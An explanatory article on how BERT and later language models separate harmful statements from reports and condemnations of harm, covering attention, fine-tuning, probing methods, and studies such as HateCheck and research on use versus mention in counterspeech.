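# How BERT and other language models tell harmful statements from reports of harm

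## The problem and how text encoders work

Websites that host public discussion use software to find abusive posts, because people write far more than moderators could read. Much of the research on such software since 2019 has used BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, or one of its successors. BERT turns a text into lists of numbers. After further training on posts that people have labelled by hand, it can sort new posts into harmful and harmless ones. The words in a post do not always settle which it is, as these three show:

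- "You people are vermin."
- "A man on the bus told me 'you people are vermin', and nobody looked up."
- "Whoever wrote 'you people are vermin' under her photo should lose the account."

The first post is a harmful statement because its writer demeans a group. The second is a report of harm, in which the target of the insult tells what happened, and the third condemns the insult. A filter that responds only to the shared phrase has to treat all three alike, so it cannot classify them all correctly. If it flags the phrase, it makes two false positives (harmless messages flagged as harmful), one of which silences the target of the insult. The alternative is to let the phrase through, which makes one false negative (a harmful message passed as harmless).

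*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) measured both errors in filters of the time with 3,728 short test cases. Perspective, a commercial filter from Google's unit Jigsaw, caught 98.6% of plain declarations of hatred towards a group but passed only 15.6% of the sentences that quote hatred in order to denounce it. SiftNinja, another commercial filter, let most sentences of both kinds through, passing 79.8% of the denunciations and catching only 7.9% of the plain hatred. Two BERT models erred in the same direction as Perspective. They caught 88.6% and 90.7% of the hatred and passed 26.6% and 32.9% of the denunciations. The researchers tested for this error because people who monitor online hate for a living had told them about it. One interviewee complained that when users quote an abuser to call him out, the system picks up the quotation.

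### From text to vectors

BERT is an encoder, a model that takes in a whole text at once and gives each piece of it, called a token, a list of numbers, called a vector. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, made up of common words and fragments of rarer ones, so the model can still process a misspelt insult as a series of known fragments. An extra token that stands for no word goes in front of every text, and its final vector is used to classify the text.

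Each token gets a starting vector, 768 numbers long in the smaller of the two BERT versions. This is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second of two texts fed in together, such as a post and its reply. At this stage, "vermin" has nearly the same vector in all three posts, because only its position differs.

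The next step, self-attention, mixes in the context. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how much the first should take from the second. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer design behind BERT, puts the whole operation in one line:

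$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Without the division by √d_k, vectors with many entries would produce such large scores that a single token would get almost all the weight.

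The calculation is short enough to do by hand for a text of two tokens, "said vermin". In this example, each vector has two entries. "Vermin" has the query (1, 2), the key (0, 1) and the value (1, 0), and "said" has the key (2, 1) and the value (0, 1).

1. The query of "vermin" scores 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 against the key of "said", and 1×0 + 2×1 = 2 against its own key.
2. Division by √2 makes these 2.83 and 1.41, and softmax turns them into weights of 0.80 and 0.20.
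3. The new vector for "vermin" is 0.80×(0, 1) + 0.20×(1, 0) = (0.20, 0.80).

If we replace "said" with "are", which has the key (0, 1) and the value (2, 0), both scores are 2 and both weights are 0.5. The vector for "vermin" becomes 0.5×(2, 0) + 0.5×(1, 0) = (1.5, 0). The same word now has a different vector because its neighbour changed. A vector that depends on the surrounding words like this is called a contextual representation. These numbers are invented, and in a real model no single entry stands for a clear-cut concept like "reported speech", but the arithmetic is the same.

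In each of its twelve layers, the smaller BERT performs twelve of these operations in parallel and passes each token's result through a small network. It has 110 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. The larger version has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Stacking layers matters because by the third or fourth layer, "vermin" can draw on a vector for "told" that already includes information from "a man" and "me". The vector for "vermin" can therefore encode that the phrase is someone else's speech, though training doesn't necessarily make it do so.

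With word vectors from before 2018, each word had the same vector in every sentence, and a simple classifier added these vectors up. The sentences "I never called him vermin, he called me that" and "He never called me vermin, I called him that" contain exactly the same words, so their sums are identical, even though the culprit and the target have changed places.

### From an encoder to a filter

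An encoder's parameters begin as random numbers, and the first round of training needs no human labels. Devlin and colleagues took 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, and trained the model to predict them from the rest of the text. In 80% of cases a blank symbol replaced the chosen token, in 10% a random token did, and in 10% the original stayed. They varied the replacement because the blank symbol never appears in real posts, so a model trained to predict only at blanks would later meet unfamiliar input. The words on both sides of the gap in "He ___ me vermin, and I cried all the way home" help the model fill it. This training rewards whatever helps the model predict words, which may well include tracking who said what to whom, though it doesn't explicitly require the model to distinguish insults from reports of insults.

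Fine-tuning turns the encoder into a filter. After the last layer, the vector of the extra front token, C, represents the whole text. A new matrix W, with one row per label, turns C into scores, and softmax(CWᵀ) turns the scores into probabilities. Training on labelled posts adjusts W and all the encoder's parameters to raise the probability of the correct label. If "harmful" scores 1.5 and "harmless" scores 0, the probability of harm is 0.82, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 flags the post. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Devlin and colleagues warn that C is a poor summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips, though the larger model was sometimes unstable on small datasets and they had to restart it several times.

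Fine-tuning is the only stage that introduces the notion of harm, through the labels. If the labelled posts contain few reports of harm, fine-tuning does little to train the model to separate reports from insults. The resulting filter may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in that dataset but is not what the label means.

BERT's successors kept the general design and mostly changed the training. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) carefully repeated the BERT experiment and found the original "significantly undertrained". According to *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024), RoBERTa trained on over ten times as much text, with new blanks chosen on each pass, and dropped BERT's second exercise, guessing whether one sentence followed another. XLNet (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019, *XLNet*) uses no blank symbol. It predicts tokens one by one in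 many shuffled orders, so that each position learns to use context from both sides. ModernBERT (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024, *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*) trained on 2 trillion tokens and accepts 8,192 at once, compared with BERT's 512, which leaves room for a whole conversation. To save time, only every third layer lets all tokens attend to each other, while the rest work within a window of 128 tokens. The newest of these models, UltraBERT (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026, *UltraBERT*), accepts 32,000 tokens. On GLUE, a benchmark of general tasks such as judging sentiment, the small versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ModernBERT and UltraBERT score 84.7, 86.4, 88.4 and 89.5. GLUE has no task that tests whether a model can tell a post that insults someone from one that reports an insult, so the ranking is only a rough guide for that purpose.

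Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, are trained to predict the next token, and each token attends only to the tokens before it. In "'You people are vermin' is what he shouted at me", the vector for "vermin" therefore cannot depend on "shouted". The tokens at the end can still draw on the whole text, and that is where the model gives its answer. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the usual way to classify with a generative model, in which the user writes an instruction, optionally with a few labelled examples, and the model produces the label as its next words. *Koa-decision* (2026) uses a stricter variant in which a fine-tuned model outputs the decision as a single token. Other systems attach a separate classifier to the last token's vector, much as with BERT.

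Earlier comparisons of encoders and one-directional models on classification mixed up the effects of design with those of size and data. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same data, alike except for the direction of attention and the training exercise. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and the one-directional model with 400 million scored 88.2. Retraining the one-directional models as encoders on 50 billion more tokens did not close the gap.

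This advantage was measured in small models. The largest pair had a billion parameters, and the generative models that companies now sell are much bigger. Park and colleagues' results suggest that greater size and more data favour generative models. Their encoders stopped improving on practical tasks after one or two trillion training tokens, while a generative model of similar size kept improving once it had learned to follow instructions. Encoders remain in use mainly because they are cheap to run over large volumes of text. Weller and colleagues counted 90 million downloads of BERT's smaller version in March 2025 alone.

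### Counting the errors

Suppose a filter goes through 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful statements. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Reports and condemnations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other harmless posts | 20 | 830 | 850 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 80 of 140, or 0.57. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here, and it is low whenever either precision or recall is low. F1 for the harmless class, computed the same way but with "passed" as the right answer, is 0.95. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, here 0.81, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. Accuracy, the share of all posts sorted correctly, is 92%, but a filter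 that never flags anything would reach 90% on these posts.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the filter flags, which is 60 of 900, or 6.7%. Among the reports and condemnations alone, it is 40 of 50, or 80%, somewhat worse than the 73% and 67% of the two BERT models on quoted denunciations in HateCheck. Without the middle row, as in a dataset with no reports, the same filter's precision rises to 0.80 and its false positive rate falls to 2.4%. A good overall score is therefore very weak evidence of how a filter handles reports of harm, unless the test includes enough of them and counts them separately.

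### What it means for a model to capture something

Researchers often write that a model "captures" tense, negation, or the difference between an insult and a report of one. This can mean that the model's vectors contain the information, that the model uses it to make its decisions, or that the ability also works on text from other sources. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

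**Information in the vectors.** The standard test for whether a model's vectors contain information about a property is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure: freeze the model, run labelled sentences through it, collect the vectors, and train the probe on them. For the posts above, the probe might take the vector of "vermin" and predict whether the word is part of someone else's speech. If it predicts correctly on new sentences, the vectors contain information that correlates with the property.

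The trouble is that the probe also learns. It might memorise that "run" is usually a verb and score well with no help from the context in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, kept that label wherever the word occurred, and trained the same probe on the nonsense. Only memorising can solve such a control task. They then defined

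$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

and tried it on parts of speech, with vectors from ELMo, a model slightly older than BERT. A linear probe, which only weighs and adds the entries of a vector, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. On accuracy alone the two look interchangeable. But the second probe could learn almost anything it was given, so its 97.3% says much less about ELMo. The measure can even reverse a ranking: ELMo's first layer beat its second on accuracy by 0.6 points and lost to it on selectivity by 5.4.

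*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in real English, but the control task always gives the word the same label, so the task may be rather trivial and unlike language. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is unclear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. This second problem matters more for harmful speech, because whether a post is a report of harm depends on the whole post.

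One way to test whether a probe is exploiting an irrelevant feature is to shuffle the labels among examples that share that feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for the internal states of two generative models during step-by-step reasoning. The probes might have been relying on a state's position in the chain, so one of the controls shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The probes still did better with the true labels. The equivalent for reports of harm would be to shuffle the labels among posts that contain the same phrase and punctuation. If a probe does no better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, it has probably learned only to detect the quotation marks.

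**Information in use.** Even when a probe passes every control, the model may not use the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes recovered tense anyway. In the simplest model, which just adds up word vectors, they were right 82.2% of the time, against 82.4% when the training pairs had mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors. In a related comparison using the same kind of model, probe accuracy was 83.7% with those vectors and 60.1% with vectors that started out random. These networks were simpler than BERT, but a model already trained on billions of words will surely also carry a great deal of information that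 a harm filter never uses.

To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its vectors and see how its output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, removed the directions the probe relied on from the vectors, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. Because removing any directions might make the predictions worse, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. With its original vectors, BERT got about 94% of the words right, but this was an easy version of the task in which the words were not blanked out.

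| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy was not reliably related to a property's importance to the model. A probe can detect where phrases begin, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing part of speech hurt it far more than removing random directions did. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but the evidence for this looks weaker, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 directions, and removing that many at random was nearly as harmful.

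A finding that a model does not use some information also applies only to the layer and task tested. The information about phrase boundaries was removed at the last layer, and BERT may have used it in earlier layers. When the words were blanked out, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about the starts of phrases lowered performance slightly, by 0.8 points compared with 0.2 for random damage. Probes do sometimes find information that a model uses. Belinkov cites an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues in which using a probe to adjust a language model's vectors improved its performance on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement.

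For the three posts, the experiment would be to fine-tune a filter, erase from its vectors whatever tells reported speech from direct speech, and count how many reports it now flags. If the count rises well beyond what random damage causes, the filter was using the difference. (Other methods, such as integrated gradients, leave the vectors alone and divide the credit for a decision among the words of the input.)

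**Ability on other text.** A filter that passes that test as well could still be relying on the wrong feature. If nearly every report in the training data has quotation marks around the insult, the filter can use quotation marks as the sign of a report. A probe will find them in the vectors, and erasing them will make the filter's decisions worse. But on a platform where people write "he goes you people are vermin and im just standing there", the filter will flag the person who was insulted. The usual evaluation would miss this because it tests the filter on a random held-out slice of the same dataset, which has the same punctuation habits. Röttger and colleagues criticize hate speech research in general on these grounds, arguing that simple decision rules can do deceptively well on held-out data with the same gaps as the training data.

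Minimal pairs are a partial remedy. The tester makes the smallest change to a text that flips its correct label, as HateCheck does with "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants". *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) generalises this to a contrast set, a group of texts close to an original, each with its own correct label. It counts a model as consistent only if the model labels every text in the set correctly. A filter that flags the insult and the report but passes the condemnation is wrong on one post out of three, so its consistency is zero. That score seems proper, since the filter has removed a post by someone it was supposed to protect.

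Minimal pairs are artificial, however. HateCheck's sentences average about nine words, most come from templates, and none needs a surrounding conversation to make sense. The other test therefore uses real posts, training the filter on one source and scoring it on another. But two groups of researchers rarely label by the same rules. If one team marks a quoted slur as harmful wherever it appears and the other marks only the speaker's own use of it, a filter that learned the first rule perfectly will misclassify quoted slurs in the second team's data. It is therefore worth comparing both teams' instructions to annotators before attributing a drop in score to the model.

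## Using harmful words and quoting them

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, and the difference between an insult and a quoted insult is an example. In "rats carry fleas", the writer uses the word "rats" to talk about animals. In "'rats' has four letters", the writer mentions the word to talk about the word itself.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of mention from a 2010 paper by Shomir Wilson. A token or set of tokens in a sentence is a mention if it refers to some property of itself. This can be nearly any property, including a word's spelling or history, but two kinds of mention matter most for harmful speech. One is attributed language, where the writer presents words as someone else's, as in "he called us vermin". The other is words cited as words, as in "'vermin'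 is a disgusting thing to call a child".

The definition does not depend on quotation marks, which is useful because people often leave them out online. For example, "He goes you people are vermin" is a mention even though the reported words have no quotation marks around them.

Paraphrases are harder to classify. Suppose a man shouts "you people are vermin" and his target later writes "he told me my family should be put down like rats". Her words give the content of what he said, but none of them were his, so it's difficult to see how they could refer to a property of themselves. On a strict reading of Wilson's definition, she has used them, though nobody would accuse her of insulting her own family. Gligorić and colleagues avoid this problem with a looser rule, instructing the models to count a paraphrase as mention if the writer is explaining an attitude towards the hateful language. They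 need this rule because their material includes replies such as "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes", which states the charge without quoting anybody exactly.

Quoting with approval causes the opposite problem. The post "My grandfather always said these people are vermin, and he was right" attributes the words to the grandfather, so they count as a mention by Wilson's definition, but the post is still a harmful statement.

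Slurs are the last hard case, because some of them offend even when quoted. The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore explain this by arguing that slurs are prohibited words, and that the prohibition covers the word itself, even in quotation. Others, such as Christopher Hom, hold that contempt is part of what a slur means, so someone who only quotes the word demeans nobody, though listeners may still take offence. In practice, a platform has to choose between these views when it decides whether a victim may spell out what someone called her. Gligorić and colleagues add that people object more to a quoted slur when a milder way of referring to it is readily available.

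### Replies that repeat the harm

Counterspeech is a reply that opposes a harmful statement, often by repeating part of it. Gligorić and colleagues used it to test whether language models can tell use from mention. They collected 1,826 pairs, each a harmful statement and a reply to it. Experts wrote the replies to the hateful statements. The other statements were false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and similar subjects, and their replies came from social media and recruited volunteers. The longest run of words that a reply shared with its statement averaged 3.44 words. Two annotators checked 160 of the texts and found that every statement in the sample used the harmful words and every reply mentioned them.

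The models then did two tasks. In the first, they classified each text as using harmful language or mentioning it. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, misclassified 20.00% of the replies to hate and 23.44% of the replies to misinformation as uses (false positives). It misclassified only 4.44% of the hateful statements and 3.89% of the misinformation as mentions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper model, tended to make the opposite error. It misclassified 20.00% of the hateful statements and 49.76% of the misinformation as mentions, but only 6.82% of the replies to hate as uses.

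The second task was to decide whether a text is hateful (or, for the other pairs, misinformation), as a moderation filter does. This time Gligorić and colleagues also tested ready-made classifiers. One was HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities. The version they tested had also been fine-tuned on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups.

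| Model | Replies to hate flagged as hateful | Hateful statements passed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24.44% | 77.78% |
| Perspective, "identity attack" score | 21.11% | 33.33% |
| Perspective, "insult" score | 4.44% | 61.11% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 17.78% | 26.67% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 25.56% | 13.33% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.11% | 22.22% |
| GPT-4 | 8.89% | 20.00% |

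HateBERT did very badly, flagging a larger share of the replies (24%) than of the hateful statements (22%). Perspective's "insult" score flagged the fewest replies, but mainly because it flagged few posts of any kind. On misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 10.21% of the replies and missed 8.02% of the false claims. A RoBERTa model trained to detect fake news was useless for this purpose because it flagged 97.93% of the replies.

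The hate set is small, probably 90 pairs. Gligorić and colleagues don't give its size, but every rate in the table is a whole number of ninetieths. GPT-4 would then have flagged eight replies and the RoBERTa classifier sixteen. Their margins of error, 5.00 and 7.51 percentage points, overlap. Another 90 pairs could easily change the ranking of the better models, but the gap between HateBERT and GPT-4 on hateful statements is too large to reverse so easily.

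The pairs are also an easy test of whether a model can tell use from mention. A reply differs from its statement in tone, length and most of its words, so the two aren't a minimal pair, and a model can often recognise the reply by its politeness or by an opening like "The claim that". A model can therefore classify such replies correctly without distinguishing use from mention, though errors on them suggest a fairly serious weakness.

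### Whether one error causes the other

Gligorić and colleagues argue that models flag counterspeech because they can't tell use from mention. Their first piece of evidence is that the two errors tend to occur on the same replies. In the second task, GPT-4 flagged as harmful 15.78% of the replies it had mistaken for uses in the first, compared with 4.54% of those it had recognised as mentions.

These figures pool hate and misinformation, and most of the pairs were about misinformation. For hate alone, GPT-4 flagged 12.5% of the replies that it had mistaken for uses and 6.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The link is much clearer for GPT-3.5 Instruct, which flagged 53.12% and 10.34%. But the two tasks were separate prompts, and the model did the second without access to its first answer, so the link might arise because confusingly worded replies are hard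 in both tasks. A model can also evidently get the label right after getting the distinction wrong, since GPT-4 let through seven in eight of the hate replies that it had mistaken for uses.

The wording of the replies gives some hints about the cause. In the misinformation set, according to Gligorić and colleagues, the models tended to flag replies that contained words like "vaccine", "gene" and "mRNA", and to pass those that contained "fake", "lying" or "misleading". They conclude that strongly worded rejections are less likely to be flagged than mild corrections. That would give people an unfortunate incentive to answer false claims less politely. However, the formula defining the two groups of replies has them the opposite way round from the text. Either the formula or the text is presumably wrong, so the finding needs checking before anyone relies on it.

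Quotation marks did not help either. GPT-4 flagged 25.00% of the misinformation replies that contained them and 9.84% of those that didn't. In the hate set, the rates were 28.57% and 7.23%, but only about seven replies had quotation marks, so the first figure represents two posts. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote especially nasty language word for word to distance themselves from it, so the filter receives worse language in those replies.

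Error rates also depended on the group under attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 14.15% of the replies that defended Jewish people and 0.39% of those that defended migrants. It also caught 98.11% of the hateful statements about Jewish people but only 53.64% of those about migrants. The model seems to have been more likely to flag any statement about some groups, whether it attacked or defended them.

The second piece of evidence comes from changing the prompt. Gligorić and colleagues tried three additions to the plain request for a label. The first was a few worked examples, some hateful and some opposing hate. The second was an instruction that explained use and mention. The third combined both and had the model reason step by step, first deciding whether the text used or mentioned the hateful language.

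| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Replies to hate flagged | Replies to misinformation flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.89% | 10.21% |
| With examples | 5.02% | 5.28% |
| With the instruction | 5.41% | 7.33% |
| With both, step by step | 1.55% | 4.18% |

The full prompt cut false positives on hate by 82.61%. Removing 19 of 23 errors would give that figure, but no reduction from eight errors would, so this test probably covered more than the original 90 replies. GPT-4 caught slightly fewer of the hateful statements, going from 80.00% to 77.61%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a larger drop in detection. Its false positives on misinformation fell by 73%, but the share of false claims it caught also fell, by 27%.

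Anyone who runs a filter on a generative model can get these useful gains by lengthening the prompt. The gains are weaker evidence about what the model lacked before, because the instruction both explains the distinction and states that a text which quotes or paraphrases hate to argue against it is not hateful. A model that could already recognise quotations, but had been applying a stricter rule to them, would improve just as much.

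### HateCheck from 2020 to 2026

HateCheck allows a closer comparison because its sentences repeat whole hateful phrases in a new setting. It has 173 cases that quote hate to denounce it, such as "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful", and 141 that refer to hate without quoting it, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". Röttger and colleagues found that the two BERT models passed 29.1% and 29.8% of the second kind, almost the same as their low scores on the first, given earlier. Perspective passed 18.4% of the same cases and SiftNinja 79.4%. The second kind mostly has no quotation marks, so unfamiliar punctuation can't have been the main problem.

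The two BERT models did take some account of context. They correctly labeled 99.0% and 100% of harmless swearing ("I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here") and still detected 82.9% and 72.9% of hate that contained swear words. Their training data probably explains this. One model was trained on 24,783 tweets and the other on 99,996, and only about one in twenty in each set was hateful. The harmless class included tweets that annotators had marked as merely offensive or abusive, which must have contained a lot of swearing. Fine-tuning therefore gave the models thousands of examples of tweets with swear words labeled "harmless". Röttger and colleagues don't count how many tweets quoted hate to condemn it, but they expect that more of this counterspeech in the training data would help. They also note that the two models have the same design but different weaknesses, which again suggests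 that the data matters.

Later researchers ran generative models on the same quoted denunciations, with very uneven results. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three fairly small open models without training examples and report the counterspeech score for one, Llama-3-8B. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current commercial models in September 2026 and report the counterspeech score for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

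| Model | Year of publication | Quoted denunciations passed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller Twitter dataset | 2020 | 26.6% |
| BERT, larger Twitter dataset | 2020 | 32.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2025 | 6.3% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 2026 | 84.4% |

Llama-3-8B did worse on counterspeech than the fine-tuned BERT models of 2020, even though it is far larger. Its macro-F1 of 84.8 on HateCheck was the best overall score of the three models, but that average hides the fact that it flagged nearly 94% of the counterspeech. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 may have been trained on HateCheck, since it did best when they gave it no definition of hate speech. If so, that training did little to help it recognize counterspeech.

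They also varied the definition of hate speech in the prompt. With Mistral-7B, adding a sentence about what does not count as hate lowered the error rate on a broad group of misleading but harmless posts from 34.8% to 23.3%. But the model then missed more hate written in disguised spelling, with errors rising from 20.8% to 29.2%. With Llama-3, more detailed definitions increased errors on misleading harmless posts. So extra instructions don't reliably help small models, and the gains that Gligorić and colleagues got from GPT-4 may not carry over to a cheap model that a platform runs itself.

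The four models from 2026 are much better. Their balanced accuracy on all of HateCheck, which averages the share of hateful posts they catch and the share of harmless posts they pass, runs from 0.953 to 0.966. MiniMax M3.1 Flash has the lowest score, and it still flags 27 of the 173 denunciations that quote hate. Wang and Song found that these errors were spread evenly over the groups mentioned in the sentences, so the quotation itself seems to cause them. MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors on HateCheck, so a platform that sent only low-confidence cases to a human would miss most of them.

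HateCheck's sentences are artificial, so they can't show how often filters make this mistake with real posts. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) partly answer that question in *Lost in Moderation*, a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services, including those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 harmless texts that the services had flagged and recorded the probable reason for each error. Counterspeech accounted for 6% to 9% of these errors across the services. Neutral sentences that contained the name of a group accounted for a larger share at four of the five services, up to 27% at Microsoft.

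The figure is a share of the errors and depends on how much counterspeech was in the data, so it doesn't show that the services handle counterspeech well. If 1% of the harmless texts were counterspeech and produced 9% of the false positives, a service would be flagging counterspeech at nine times the average rate. Hartmann and colleagues' sample contains only errors, so it doesn't show the actual rate.

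### Finding the words of other people

A filter could work in two steps, first finding someone else's words in a text and then judging what the writer does with them. Literary scholars have worked on the first step because they want to know which parts of a novel belong to the narrator and which to a character. Brunner, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *To BERT or not to BERT*, built programs that look for four ways of representing speech, thought and writing in German texts.

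- Direct speech quotes the words: He said, "You people are vermin."
- Indirect speech paraphrases them in a subordinate clause: He said that we were vermin.
- Free indirect speech gives a person's thoughts in the narrator's grammar, with no "he thought" to introduce them: He looked round the bus. Vermin, all of them. Who had let them in?
- What Brunner and colleagues call reported speech only mentions that someone spoke: He insulted us.

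The examples here are new, not taken from the paper. The researchers trained a separate model for each form to classify every token as belonging to that form or not. In each model, a small network reads the language model's vectors in sequence. They compared BERT with FLAIR, a model that reads a text character by character, once forwards and once backwards. Both had extra training on German texts from the 19th and early 20th centuries. The table gives average F1 scores over three runs and, for comparison, the F1 between two human annotators, which measures how closely their markings match.

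| Form | BERT | FLAIR | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Indirect | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Free indirect | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Reported | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

BERT is about as good as a person at finding indirect speech, which has the regular grammar of "he said that". It also matches people on reported speech, but people often disagree about what counts as reported speech. Its weakness is clearest with free indirect speech, where 80% of the tokens it marked were correct but it found only 44% of those it should have marked. This form has no introductory verb or quotation mark, and a reader recognises it because the narrator would not say such a thing. The score for this form is less certain than the others because the test set had only 98 passages, marked by one person. Brunner and colleagues also warn that some examples in the training data were probably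 left unmarked.

People do something similar on social media when they imitate an opponent. Someone who posts "Oh no, the vermin are moving in next door, quick, lock up the silver" may be mocking a bigot by putting the bigot's thoughts into their own sentences. If BERT misses more than half of free indirect speech in novels, where the narrator has had chapters to establish a voice, it is unlikely to do better on a post of fifteen words. Nobody has measured this with Brunner and colleagues' programs, though, and old German prose is very different from online comments.

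### Judging a quotation

Even a perfect quotation finder would leave the second step undone, which is to judge the writer's attitude to the quoted words. It would mark the same words as direct speech in "He said 'you people are vermin', and I cried" and "He said 'you people are vermin', and he was right". Only the last few words of each sentence express the writer's attitude.

Wang and Song asked each model for a label and a short reason. Where MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged posts, its stated reasons were that the text repeated a derogatory phrase and was hateful "even though it is presented as a quotation". A model's stated reason may not be the true cause of its decision. But if this one is roughly accurate, the model could recognize a quotation but had no rule for how to label it, because the prompt didn't define hate speech. Human annotators face the same ambiguity. Gligorić and colleagues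 give the example of a typical annotation question that asks whether a text contains hateful language. A post that condemns a quoted insult does contain such language, so an annotator who takes the question literally will say yes, and a filter trained on the answers will learn to flag counterspeech.

The opposite rule, under which mentioned words never count as hateful, is easy to exploit. Anyone could write "as people round here like to say, you people are vermin" and claim to be quoting. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that writers can hide their meaning this way and that their own prompts might let such posts through. Their experiment couldn't measure how often this happens, because the replies they used all oppose the words they repeat. HateCheck's quoted cases are all denunciations too. Both tests therefore reward a model for letting quotations through, without penalising it if it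 would also let through those that approve of the quoted words.

A post may also quote some harmful words and use others. For example, "Only a filthy [slur] would write 'you people are vermin'" condemns the quoted insult but adds another. Use and mention are properties of particular words, but a filter normally gives the whole post one label. To label this post correctly, the filter has to disregard the quoted words and still detect the insult in the rest.

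Then there are quotations with no stated attitude at all, which is how many victims tell what happened to them. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built a test for Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians write online. It includes 72 pairs of sentences with the same slur and nearly the same wording. In their English translation, one pair reads "She was called [slur]" and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong". They hid the slur itself, so that a classifier had to go by the surrounding words. The best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly but got both halves right in only 82% of the pairs. It passed all 72 condemnations, and its mistakes were harmful sentences that it let through. (They did not test BERT. A large generative model scored 100%, but they call it the "author-model ceiling", so it may have had a part in writing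 the test.)

Yadav and Bhardwaj label the second sentence harmless and the first misogynistic, because they treat the first as a use of the slur. It is a mention by Wilson's definition, since it attributes the slur to whoever said it. It reads like a report of harm, and a woman could write the same sentence about her sister. A classifier that scored 100% on these pairs would have learned to allow a quoted slur when the writer condemns it and to flag it when the writer only tells what happened.

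## Whether the writer is committed to a claim

Someone who writes "My boss says that valley people are thieves" vouches that the boss said this, but not that it is true. Linguists use the term speaker commitment for how far a writer presents a claim as true, rather than attributing, questioning or denying it. Researchers who build language software often call it event factuality. A filter that could detect which claims a writer is committed to might flag statements that valley people are thieves and pass mere reports of them.

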